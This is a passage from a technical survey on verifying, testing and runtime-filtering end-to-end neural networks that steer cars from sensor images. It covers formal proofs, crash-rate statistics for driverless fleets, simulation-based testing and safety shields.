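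The verification tool Verisig had to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the hallway would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. It checked the range in thin slices. The car's scanner has 1,081 beams, but the largest network Verisig could handle used 41. For that network, each slice took over three hours on average, and 2 of the 100 did not finish within a day. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the scanner and, to a lesser extent, the car's motion.

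Ivanov and colleagues then drove a real car with each of the twelve 21-beam networks, which had been trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. They ran each network ten times with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and ten times with them uncovered. Verisig had completed proofs for seven of the twelve networks.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
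|---|---|---|
| 2 DDPG networks with a proof | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG networks without a proof | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 TD3 networks with a proof | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 TD3 network without a proof | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that in the covered hallway the proofs correlated strongly with safe driving. But 90% of runs there were safe for networks without a proof, compared with 91% for networks with one. Some of the networks without a proof may have been safe even though Verisig could not verify them.

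In the uncovered hallway, the two DDPG networks with proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs. The proofs were correct but assumed that every beam measures the distance to a wall, and beams that bounced off shiny surfaces made it look as if there was a gap. The training algorithm predicted the outcome far better than the existence of a proof. The one earlier warning sign was that Verisig needed thinner slices for the DDPG networks than for the TD3 networks, which suggests that the DDPG networks were more sensitive to their inputs.

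Simulations with five beams missing near the corner reproduced the crashes, so the scanner model could have included this fault, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that withstood it.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) separates verifying a model from checking whether it fits a new environment. It first verifies a model in which the probabilities of perception errors can vary within set ranges, then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that those ranges still hold. The paper demonstrates this on a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill.

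### Computing what a camera would record

A camera's image depends on colours, lighting and which objects hide others, as well as on distances. In a computer-generated scene, all of this is known exactly. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues divided such scenes into regions within which the camera records the same image, pixel for pixel. Running the network once is then enough to determine what the vehicle does anywhere in a region. Detailed scenes contain far too many of these regions to compute.

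*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces them with interval images, which give each pixel a range of colours instead of a single colour. The ranges include every image the camera could record from a given region. If a red surface 10 metres away always hides a green one 20 metres away, the pixel stays red. If the red surface covers the pixel from only some positions in the region, the range has to include both colours and everything between.

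The verifier α,β-CROWN then determines which of three outputs (left, straight or right) the network could give for images in those ranges. The method moves the region accordingly and repeats, branching when several outputs are possible. If a branch touches an object, the method splits the region into smaller pieces to check whether the collision can really happen.

Habeeb and colleagues tested this method on a drone that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The method settled 28 cases, proving 21 safe and finding collisions in the other seven. Most started from a cube only one centimetre wide. In one simple scene, every path from such a cube was safe, but some paths from a three-centimetre cube led to a collision.

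The computation was also slow. A proof for 10.5 metres of flight through a model of part of London took more than three days. Five other cases, each with a 25.5-metre route, were still unresolved after 20 hours. The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves and that the camera always points the same way, but a car's camera changes direction whenever the car turns.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes the perception system's errors instead of its images. It examines a simulated electric vehicle that keeps its lane using LaneNet, a lane-detection network. It replaces the camera and LaneNet with a simpler model of their errors, chosen so that the controller provably keeps the car's tracking error under control. Tests then measure how often LaneNet's actual errors fit this model, and how far the proof can be trusted depends on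 their results. The approach also requires a separate perception system whose output has a known meaning, which an end-to-end steering network lacks.

### Learned stand-ins for the camera

The generative networks described in the previous section can also replace P in the closed loop. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) connected one to a network that steers an aircraft on the ground, and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from a large range of starting states and end up near the centre. The proof assumes that the camera's images are among those the generator can produce.

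*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) added the vehicle's motion and joined several steps into one larger network. The verifier then does not need to enclose the possible states in a new shape after every step, which limits the wrapping effect. The study applied this method to taxiing and emergency braking.

These generators also take random numbers as input, which makes their images more varied. The verifier has to consider every value of those numbers, so the set of images becomes much larger than what a camera would record. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random input, so each state produces exactly one image.

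In one test, a car in the CARLA simulator starts at about 22 km/h and brakes for a stopped vehicle 6 to 8 metres ahead. It has to avoid a collision and finish no more than 3.5 metres from the vehicle. Over ten small sets of starting states, the proved range for the car's safety margin was 0.48 metres wide on average, compared with 1.83 metres when the generator had a random input.

The new generator made the proofs much tighter but only slightly more faithful to the simulator. Drives with its images differed from drives with CARLA's images by an average of 4.5% of each quantity's range, compared with 5.3% for the older type. These figures are measurements from 20 starting states, not proved bounds, so developers can't add them to the proof as a safety margin. The generator also learns to reproduce mainly the parts of the image that affect one particular braking network, so developers who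 retrain that network may need a new generator.

### Steering between clear and degraded images

Ghalan and colleagues recorded images along a route in CARLA instead of modeling the camera. They computed bounds on the steering for degraded versions of those images, and used the car's motion to work out how large a steering error it could tolerate.

The simulated Tesla Model 3 drove at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h) with no other traffic. One route was a highway loop and the other was a 2.3-kilometre lap of an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, a large network similar to PilotNet learned from a program that steers towards a point ahead on the lane's centre line. Smaller networks then learned to copy the large one, a technique called distillation, because bound propagation takes longer for larger networks.

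Each road had two small networks, one trained only in clear conditions and one trained on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had about 5,000 and 15,000 ReLUs. The arterial road needed about 51,000 and 102,000, so its larger network was almost as large as the one it copied, which had 107,000.

For each position along the route, CARLA produced a clear image and a degraded image from exactly the same viewpoint. The set to verify contains every blend of the two:

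x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The strength s is the only unknown, so the verifier can easily split its range. Ghalan and colleagues used 16 pieces per position and applied CROWN to each. With only four pieces, looser bounds put one case at 1.07 times the limit.

### From lane width to a steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors. The cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car's centre and the lane's centre. It can reach (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres before any part of the car leaves the lane.

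The bicycle model converts this distance into a steering error. With speed v and wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δδ turns the car at a rate of vΔδ/L, so after t seconds its heading is off by vΔδt/L. Multiplying by v gives a sideways speed of v²Δδt/L. Over T seconds, this adds up to a sideways distance of

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

Setting y to the available 0.668 metres (CTE) gives the largest tolerable Δδ. The network outputs steering as a fraction of its maximum angle δmax, which is 70 degrees or 1.222 radians, so the tolerance is

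2L·CTE / (v²T²δmax) = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.9408² × 1.85² × 1.222) = 0.0120.

This is 0.84 degrees at the front wheels.

All the quantities except T come from the car, the lane and the chosen speed. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. It therefore has to represent everything about the closed loop that the calculation leaves out, including how the network responds once the car has drifted. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds based on the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial road.

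The tolerance applies to the average steering change over a lap, because a brief error that reverses has little effect on the car's path. The change at each position is the difference between the network's steering for the degraded image and its steering for the clear one, and leftward and rightward changes cancel in the average. The proof succeeds if the average stays within the tolerance for every combination of degradation strengths, which may differ between positions. An earlier version that used the worst single image rejected networks that drove well.

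Running the network on 1,330 images, one for each of ten strengths at the arterial road's 133 positions, and averaging the most extreme result from each position would find the worst combination of those strengths. This works because the images are fixed in advance, so the choice at one position does not affect the steering at another. Ghalan and colleagues emphasise that there are 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but finding the worst one does not require testing them all. The proof also covers all the strengths between those ten.

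### What the study found

The team drove each network for three laps in each condition at full strength. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the proof succeeds automatically because it compares the clear image with itself.

| Road and training | Condition | Largest cross-track error | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Succeeded |
| | Night | Left the lane | Failed |
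| | Low sun | Left the lane | Failed |
| Highway, mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Succeeded |
| | Night | 0.26 m | Succeeded |
| | Low sun | 0.16 m | Succeeded |
| Arterial, clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Failed |
| | Night | Left the lane | Failed |
| | Low sun | Left the lane | Failed |
| Arterial, mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | Failed |
| | Night | 0.30 m | Failed |
| | Low sun | 0.67 m | Succeeded |

On the highway, all six results match the driving, but T came from driving on the same road, which weakens this evidence. The match does not depend on the exact value of T, since the highway results stay the same when T varies by a factor of 1.7, which changes the tolerance by a factor of almost three. The arterial road is the fairer test, and four of the six results match there.

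In both mismatches, the network trained on mixed conditions stayed in its lane but the proof failed. When the fog or night effect had the same strength along the whole road, whatever that strength was, the network's average steering change was within the tolerance. The average exceeded the tolerance, by 18% in fog and 21% at night, only when the strength varied along the road in the most harmful pattern. Ghalan and colleagues found actual combinations of strengths that produced these results, so they were not artefacts of loose bounds.

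Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to thicken and thin every 14 metres in exactly the wrong pattern. Even so, the failed proof in fog may have been a useful warning. When the team trained 16 more networks on mixed conditions for this road, none passed a stricter driving test, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there.

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering change at full strength was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so the network would have passed a check of the full condition alone. The worst values occurred at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun.

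Ghalan and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures lay between the test cases. But the car left its lane on laps driven at full strength, where the calculated steering change was acceptable, so the intermediate strengths cannot explain those crashes. The calculation missed the failure at full strength, and the proof gave the right answer because it also covered other strengths. The same is true of the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway, where only a varying strength exceeded the tolerance. The fog result on the arterial road is also very close to the limit, since reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring it from 1.01 to below 1.

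### Where a successful proof could mislead

Averaging over a whole lap may explain the missed failures. Suppose a network's steering is wrong by ten times the tolerance at five successive positions out of 133 and perfect everywhere else. The average error is 0.38 times the tolerance, so the proof succeeds. But an error that large takes the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds, and the five positions cover about eight seconds of driving. Errors to the left in one bend and to the right in another can also cancel in the average, although the car would leave its lane in both.

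Averaging over each stretch of about T seconds would match the derivation better, but it would require more images. The positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so a 1.85-second stretch contains only one or two.

The proof also measures changes from the network's own steering in clear conditions, which may already be wrong. In low sun on the arterial road, the proof succeeded for the network trained on mixed conditions, but that network's largest cross-track error was 0.67 metres, which used up all the available room. The proof does not cover images from positions off the recorded path either. If the car drifts half a metre, its camera images fall outside the set that the bounds describe, and only the fitted value of T accounts for what happens next.

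The blended images show distant objects more clearly than real fog of intermediate density would. Suppose dense fog preserves 61% of an object's contrast at 10 metres and 8% at 50 metres. Under the standard physical model, fog half as dense would preserve 78% and 29%. A blend at s = 0.5 preserves 80% and 54%, so lane markings at 50 metres have nearly twice the contrast they should. Ghalan and colleagues tried the physical model, but the network reacted far more strongly to the fog it produced than to CARLA's own fog. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

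The tolerable steering error also shrinks with the square of the speed. If T stayed at 1.85 seconds, it would fall from 0.84 degrees at 20 mph to about 0.11 degrees at 90 km/h, a more typical highway speed. Other vehicles would add another difficulty, because a single strength s cannot describe where they might be.

The prediction about intermediate strengths is easy to test, because the simulator can produce both images at every moment and feed the network a blend of them. Ghalan and colleagues have left laps driven on blended images for future work.

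## Testing, and how much evidence it gives

A proof like Ghalan and colleagues' covers every strength of fog between two images, but only at the places on the road where someone captured those images. Driving the car tests everything at once, including traffic and weather that nobody has described mathematically. But serious crashes are rare, so estimating how often they happen requires driving an enormous distance.

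### What crash-free miles can show

Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn).

If the fatal crash rate F is 3/n per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is e⁻³, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the car would probably have had at least one fatal crash in that distance. If it has had none, the rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence.

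Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

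A car with half the human death rate could still fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testing takes even more driving on roads with fewer fatal crashes. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that showing an improvement would take 6.62 billion kilometres on an interstate with one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes in that distance, and an automated car would have to have no more than four for the improvement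 to be statistically significant.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The 3/n rule works only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, which Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strictly speaking, every software update resets the count. If a company replaces its software every 10 million miles, a version with no fatal crashes supports only the claim that its rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is more than 27 times the US average.

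Test miles driven before an update still have some value as evidence, because many updates change little. But the company needs evidence that a particular update has not made the driving worse. In a modular system, engineers may be able to show that new parking software leaves the lane-keeping code untouched. Retraining an end-to-end network can change every parameter, so a fix for one junction may alter the steering on an unrelated bend. In 2019, PilotNet's simulation scores rose while the car became less stable on the road, so better scores in simulation may not be enough evidence either.

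### Crash records of driverless fleets

When Kalra and Paddock published their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Google's project has since become Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 times as far without a human driver. Waymo publishes its own crash comparison, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent one made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Fortune (2026) reported figures for Tesla's much smaller robotaxi fleet in Austin.

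| Source | Driving | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million driverless miles, to June 2026 | Human drivers in the same areas | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 2021–2024 | 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes that a person would report to police |
| Fortune | About 800,000 Tesla robotaxi miles, to mid-January 2026 | Tesla's figure for human drivers | About four times as many crashes |

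Only the Tesla figures concern an end-to-end policy in the sense used here. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and their software keeps explicit descriptions of nearby objects and roads. Waymo's record is good evidence that automated driving can be safer than average human driving, but it is not evidence about a network that steers from camera images alone.

Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the human figure is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance. The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a single unchanging system with no deaths. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare, and relies on separate checks before each release. It also considers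 its mileage too small to draw a separate conclusion about fatal crashes.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and raises the rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area without that adjustment. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%.

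Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the automated-vehicle data. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded 78% of the 736 incidents across all companies. The remaining incidents included 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

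The results for particular kinds of crash are much less certain. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of the other vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's newer data, which cover more miles, show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

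Both comparisons exclude motorways, and neither adjusts for the time of day. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so doing better than the average driver is a lower standard than driving as well as an attentive one.

The Tesla record is much weaker evidence, although it looks bad. Fortune counted 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles, against Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true average could be anywhere from 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash, which is still worse than the human figure. But the two figures may not cover the same kinds of crash. If 78% of Tesla's crashes were also too minor for a police report, about three would remain, or one every 265,000 miles. The true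 share of such minor crashes is probably lower, because a rule change in June 2025 had already removed some trivial incidents from the reports. For most of the period, a Tesla employee rode in each car and could stop it, so the record reflects the software and the employee together.

Tesla reports a far better figure for customers' cars, one crash every 5.3 million miles. The Next Web points out that Tesla used its own method and that the figure covers driving under human supervision. Tesla acknowledges uncertainty about unreported crashes and differences in reporting criteria, but considers its own manually driven cars the most direct comparison. However, drivers choose when to switch the system on and may take over in the most difficult situations, so the figure measures the human and the software together.

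### The probability of a safe run

A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) uses the CARLA simulator to estimate the probability η that a steering network completes a run safely.

The method runs the simulation n times and counts the share of safe runs, η̂. A standard inequality limits how often this share can mislead:

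P(|η̂ − η| > θ) ≤ 2e^(−2nθ²).

Here θ is the error the tester will accept, and γ is the accepted probability of a larger error. Setting the right-hand side to γ and solving for n gives the required number of runs:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

The tester needs 738 runs when θ and γ are both 0.05, and 26,492 when both are 0.01. The formula works for any network and any simulator because it uses only the count of safe and unsafe runs. The tester can calculate the number of runs in advance and divide them among many computers.

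An error of 0.01 is too large to establish whether failures are as rare as one in a million. If all 26,492 runs are safe, the formula guarantees only that at least 99% of such runs would be. The 3/n rule gives a tighter bound from the same result, a failure rate below about one in 8,800. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

The probability also depends on which conditions the tester includes. Michelmore and colleagues trained networks to take the first exit of a roundabout at noon in clear weather, and tested them in other weather as well. One network was safe in every run under the training conditions. Its estimated probability of being safe was 0.87 across the conditions without rain, and 0.58 when rain was included.

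Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) later proved lower bounds on such probabilities, instead of estimating them by sampling, in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They divided the possible states into regions and worked backwards from the goal, calculating how likely the system was to reach it safely from each region. Their tasks were small control problems without camera images, and the proofs apply to a learned model of how the system moves.

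### Uncertainty as a warning

Michelmore and colleagues used Bayesian variants of PilotNet. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, or parameter, instead of one fixed value. Drawing a value for every weight produces a complete network, and repeating this gives many slightly different networks. Their outputs should be similar for familiar images and vary more for unfamiliar ones.

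Disagreement among the sampled networks can also reveal when a single output would average two good manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Michelmore and colleagues therefore measured the share of sampled networks whose steering was close to the chosen command. They also used mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. It is high when each network assigns high probability to a different answer, and zero when they all make the same uncertain prediction.

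The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. It slowed down when mutual information was high or when fewer than 70% of the sampled networks agreed with the command. Below 60% agreement, it braked and signalled for a human to take over. In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car still completed every run without signalling for a human to take over.

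The improvement is large, but the task favoured the method. The researchers chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed as the car approached an obstacle, and stopping was always a good response. On a motorway, an unnecessary stop could cause a crash. The choice of approximation for the distribution of weights also affected safety. On the roundabout, the car left the safe area more often with the approximation that gave the widest spread of predictions (estimated safety 0.77) than with one that gave a narrower spread (0.91), although a wide spread can help detect obstacles.

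The earlier *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) shows how much of a problem false alarms could be. In a simple simulator, at about 15 mph, high mutual information predicted 73% of crashes about three seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in 28% of normal cases. If a crash were imminent at one moment in a thousand, only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine.

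### Altered images and disagreeing networks

Most random tests cover situations the network handles well, so testers also search directly for failures. They then need a way to recognise a wrong steering command without a written specification.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses transformations that should leave the right command roughly unchanged, such as different brightness, blur, fog or rain. If θ is the steering for the original image and θ′ the steering for the altered one, the test passes when

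(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on ordinary images and λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 5, the steering may change by up to 2.2 times the network's typical error. This makes the test more lenient for less accurate networks.

Tian, Pei and colleagues tested three networks from a public driving competition and found more than 1,000 errors. They checked the results by hand and reported few false alarms. However, they also shifted and rotated images, which can change the correct steering, as in the training of ALVINN and DAVE-2.

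*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image on which they agree and changes it step by step until one of them disagrees. It also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. To keep the images plausible, it allows only certain changes, such as different lighting or small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

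DeepXplore found thousands of errors across 15 networks, including three based on DAVE-2, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network steered towards a guardrail after the image was darkened. Because the method looks for disagreements between networks, it cannot find a mistake that they all share, and a disagreement does not always show which network is wrong.

Search methods can also produce images that fall outside the task. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella examined five such methods on image classification. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, though the correct label had sometimes changed. The study did not cover driving, so the share of realistic failures in steering tests could be higher or lower.

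Testing a network on a single image, even a realistic one, can reveal an error in only one steering command. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) found that tests on recorded images missed many safety violations that appeared when the network drove in simulation, but that large errors on recorded images always led to serious violations when it drove. An open-loop search can therefore find dangerous networks, but finding no large errors is weak evidence that a network is safe.

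### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Scenario search looks for failures in closed-loop simulation. The tester describes a situation with a few numbers, such as the car's speed, the thickness of the fog and the moment a pedestrian steps out. After each run, a score measures how close the car came to a collision. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the most dangerous scenarios, changes them slightly and runs them again.

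Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, used evolutionary search to test a camera-based emergency braking system. They added decision trees that learned which combinations of conditions were dangerous and directed the search towards them. The search found 78% more distinct critical scenarios with the trees than without them. The trees also gave engineers a readable description of the conditions under which the system was likely to fail.

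A list of failures does not show how often they would happen. A hundred collisions with a pedestrian who sprints out of thick fog may matter less than one in ordinary traffic. Testers also cannot compare two cars by the number of failures found unless the searches were equally thorough.

### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more common, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes extremely hard, which happens in one of every 100,000 simulated journeys. Estimating the crash rate to within 20% by ordinary sampling would take about 9.6 million runs, because that precision requires about 96 crashes, just as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required 96 deaths.

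The tester can instead make the vehicle ahead brake that hard in one of every ten runs, which is 10,000 times too often. Each crash then counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. About 900 runs now give the same precision. This is called importance sampling, and in general each run x has the weight

p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Real systems fail in more than one way, and nobody knows these ways in advance, so the gains are usually smaller. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used an algorithm that learned which highway traffic to simulate and was 2 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reported gains of 1,000 to 100,000 times.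 They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, leaving uneventful moments out of the training.

These methods reduce the number of runs but still need an accurate model of ordinary traffic. If drivers brake that hard ten times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. The algorithm may also miss a whole type of failure, which would make the estimate too low, and the calculated margin of error might not reflect this.

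### Testing in generated worlds

Traditional simulators draw scenes from hand-made 3D models, which limits their variety and realism. A world model learns from recordings to generate what the car's sensors would record next, given the recent past and the car's own actions. Ghalan and colleagues cite one such system, NVIDIA's OmniDreams (2026), which generates a world in real time for closed-loop simulation. Testers can use such models to generate situations that are rare in recordings, but the generated world may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, if the training recordings contain few collisions, the model may show a pedestrian getting out of the way when a real one would not.

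Another approach keeps an ordinary simulator and changes only its images. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add weather and surroundings that the simulator lacked. A separate network checked whether the altered images kept the same road layout, with a false-positive rate as low as 3%. Tests in the altered scenes exposed failures that the original simulator had not.

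*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reconstructs a recorded scene in 3D and generates images in advance from positions the car might reach. It gives more weight to images close to where the policy's plan would take the car. Its scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best open-loop measure. The method can therefore substitute for a simulator with less computation, but the comparison does not show how well either predicts driving on a road.

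### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

The most direct way to check simulated tests is to repeat them with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this on a test track, using a pedestrian dummy and a car that ran Baidu's Apollo software. Just over 60% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation was therefore useful for choosing which track tests to run. But they ran at most a few dozen tests, and Apollo is a modular system that may depend less on the exact appearance of the images than a steering network does.

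*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared steering networks on a small physical car and on a detailed virtual copy of the car and its track. Some results carried over to the physical car, but others differed despite the close match. The network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict some of the real outcomes.

Results can also differ between simulators. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same pedestrian scenarios in two commercial simulators, found notable differences in which ones led to safety violations, and recommended using more than one simulator. Even a single simulator may not give the same result twice. To make their laps in CARLA repeatable, Ghalan and colleagues had to fix the simulator's time steps, synchronise the steering commands with them and turn off the background loading of image detail.

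A simulator does not have to be perfect to reduce the amount of road testing. *Sim2Val* (2025) runs the same situations on the road and in simulation, and uses the correlation ρ between the two sets of results to correct the road estimate with many additional simulated runs. If simulation is so cheap that its own sampling error is negligible, the variance of the estimate falls to

1 − ρ²

times its original value. With a correlation of 0.9, a tester needs about a fifth as many road miles for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester still needs three quarters of them.

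A poor simulator therefore saves little road testing, but it doesn't have to bias the result, because the real measurements correct it. The method is harder to use for crashes. If none occur in the road tests, testers cannot check how well simulated crashes match real ones. They can use more frequent events instead, such as hard braking or near misses, but they need separate evidence that these events predict crashes.

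## Limiting the network while the car drives

Testing may miss rare failures, and current tools can prove little about a large driving network. A runtime filter avoids part of this problem. It is separate from the network and checks or corrects the network's commands while the car drives. If engineers can prove that no harmful command gets past the filter, they don't have to prove anything about the network. But a filter can only enforce requirements written in terms of quantities the car can measure.

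### Limits on steering angle and rate

The simplest filter limits how far and how fast the front wheels turn. It replaces each command with the nearest steering angle δₜ for which

|δₜ| ≤ AL/v² and |δₜ − δₜ₋₁| ≤ (JL/v²)Δt.

Here A and J are the highest lateral acceleration and jerk that the engineers accept, L is the wheelbase, v is the speed and Δt is the time between commands. With the figures from Regulation 171 (3 metres per second squared and 5 metres per second cubed) and a 3-metre wheelbase, at 25 metres per second the wheels can turn at most 0.8 degrees from straight ahead, at up to 1.4 degrees per second. At 10 metres per second, the limits are 5.2 degrees and 8.6 degrees per second.

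An engineer can read a few lines of code to confirm that no command exceeds these limits, whatever the network outputs. The filter would stretch the motorway flick in the earlier example from 0.1 seconds to 0.36. However, it has no information about the lane, so the car whose network steers 10% too little on the 200-metre bend would still run off the road.

The jerk limit would also prevent the car from swerving around the pedestrian in the earlier example, because the car would move only about half a metre sideways instead of 1.5 metres. Engineers could design the filter to relax the limits in an emergency, but it would then have to detect one.

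### A simple controller as a fallback

A filter can also replace the network's command with one from a simpler controller. Lui Sha described this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller runs the system only while the simple one could still recover from whatever happens next.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the fallback controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the filter checks the distance 30 times a second, the car travels 0.7 metres between checks, so the fallback has to take over while at least 34 metres remain. Until then, the filter can leave the network's commands unchanged.

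The fallback doesn't have to drive as well as the network, so it is easier to produce than PIRL's programs, which had to replace the network completely and were slower as a result. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses short programs, proved safe, as fallbacks. Its filters, called shields, predict the next state with a mathematical model of the system and evaluate a polynomial at that state. If the result is positive, the shield uses the program instead of the network.

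Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, simplified the test. For a drone with tilt η and rotation speed ω, their shield computes a safe command

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and uses it whenever the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59. If η is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, κ is about −0.23. The shield would pass a network command of −0.5 unchanged but replace a command of 0.5 with −0.23.

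Across eight simulated control systems, Shi and colleagues report that their shields prevented every safety violation. Compared with the earlier shields, they took less than half the computing time and intervened about a third less often. The algorithm set the threshold of 0.59 by searching for a value that kept unnecessary interventions low. The safety proof for this design has to cover any deviation from κ of up to 0.59, not only κ itself, because the system follows the network most of the time.

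### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. Engineers define a safety margin h that is zero or positive when the car is in a safe state and negative otherwise. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

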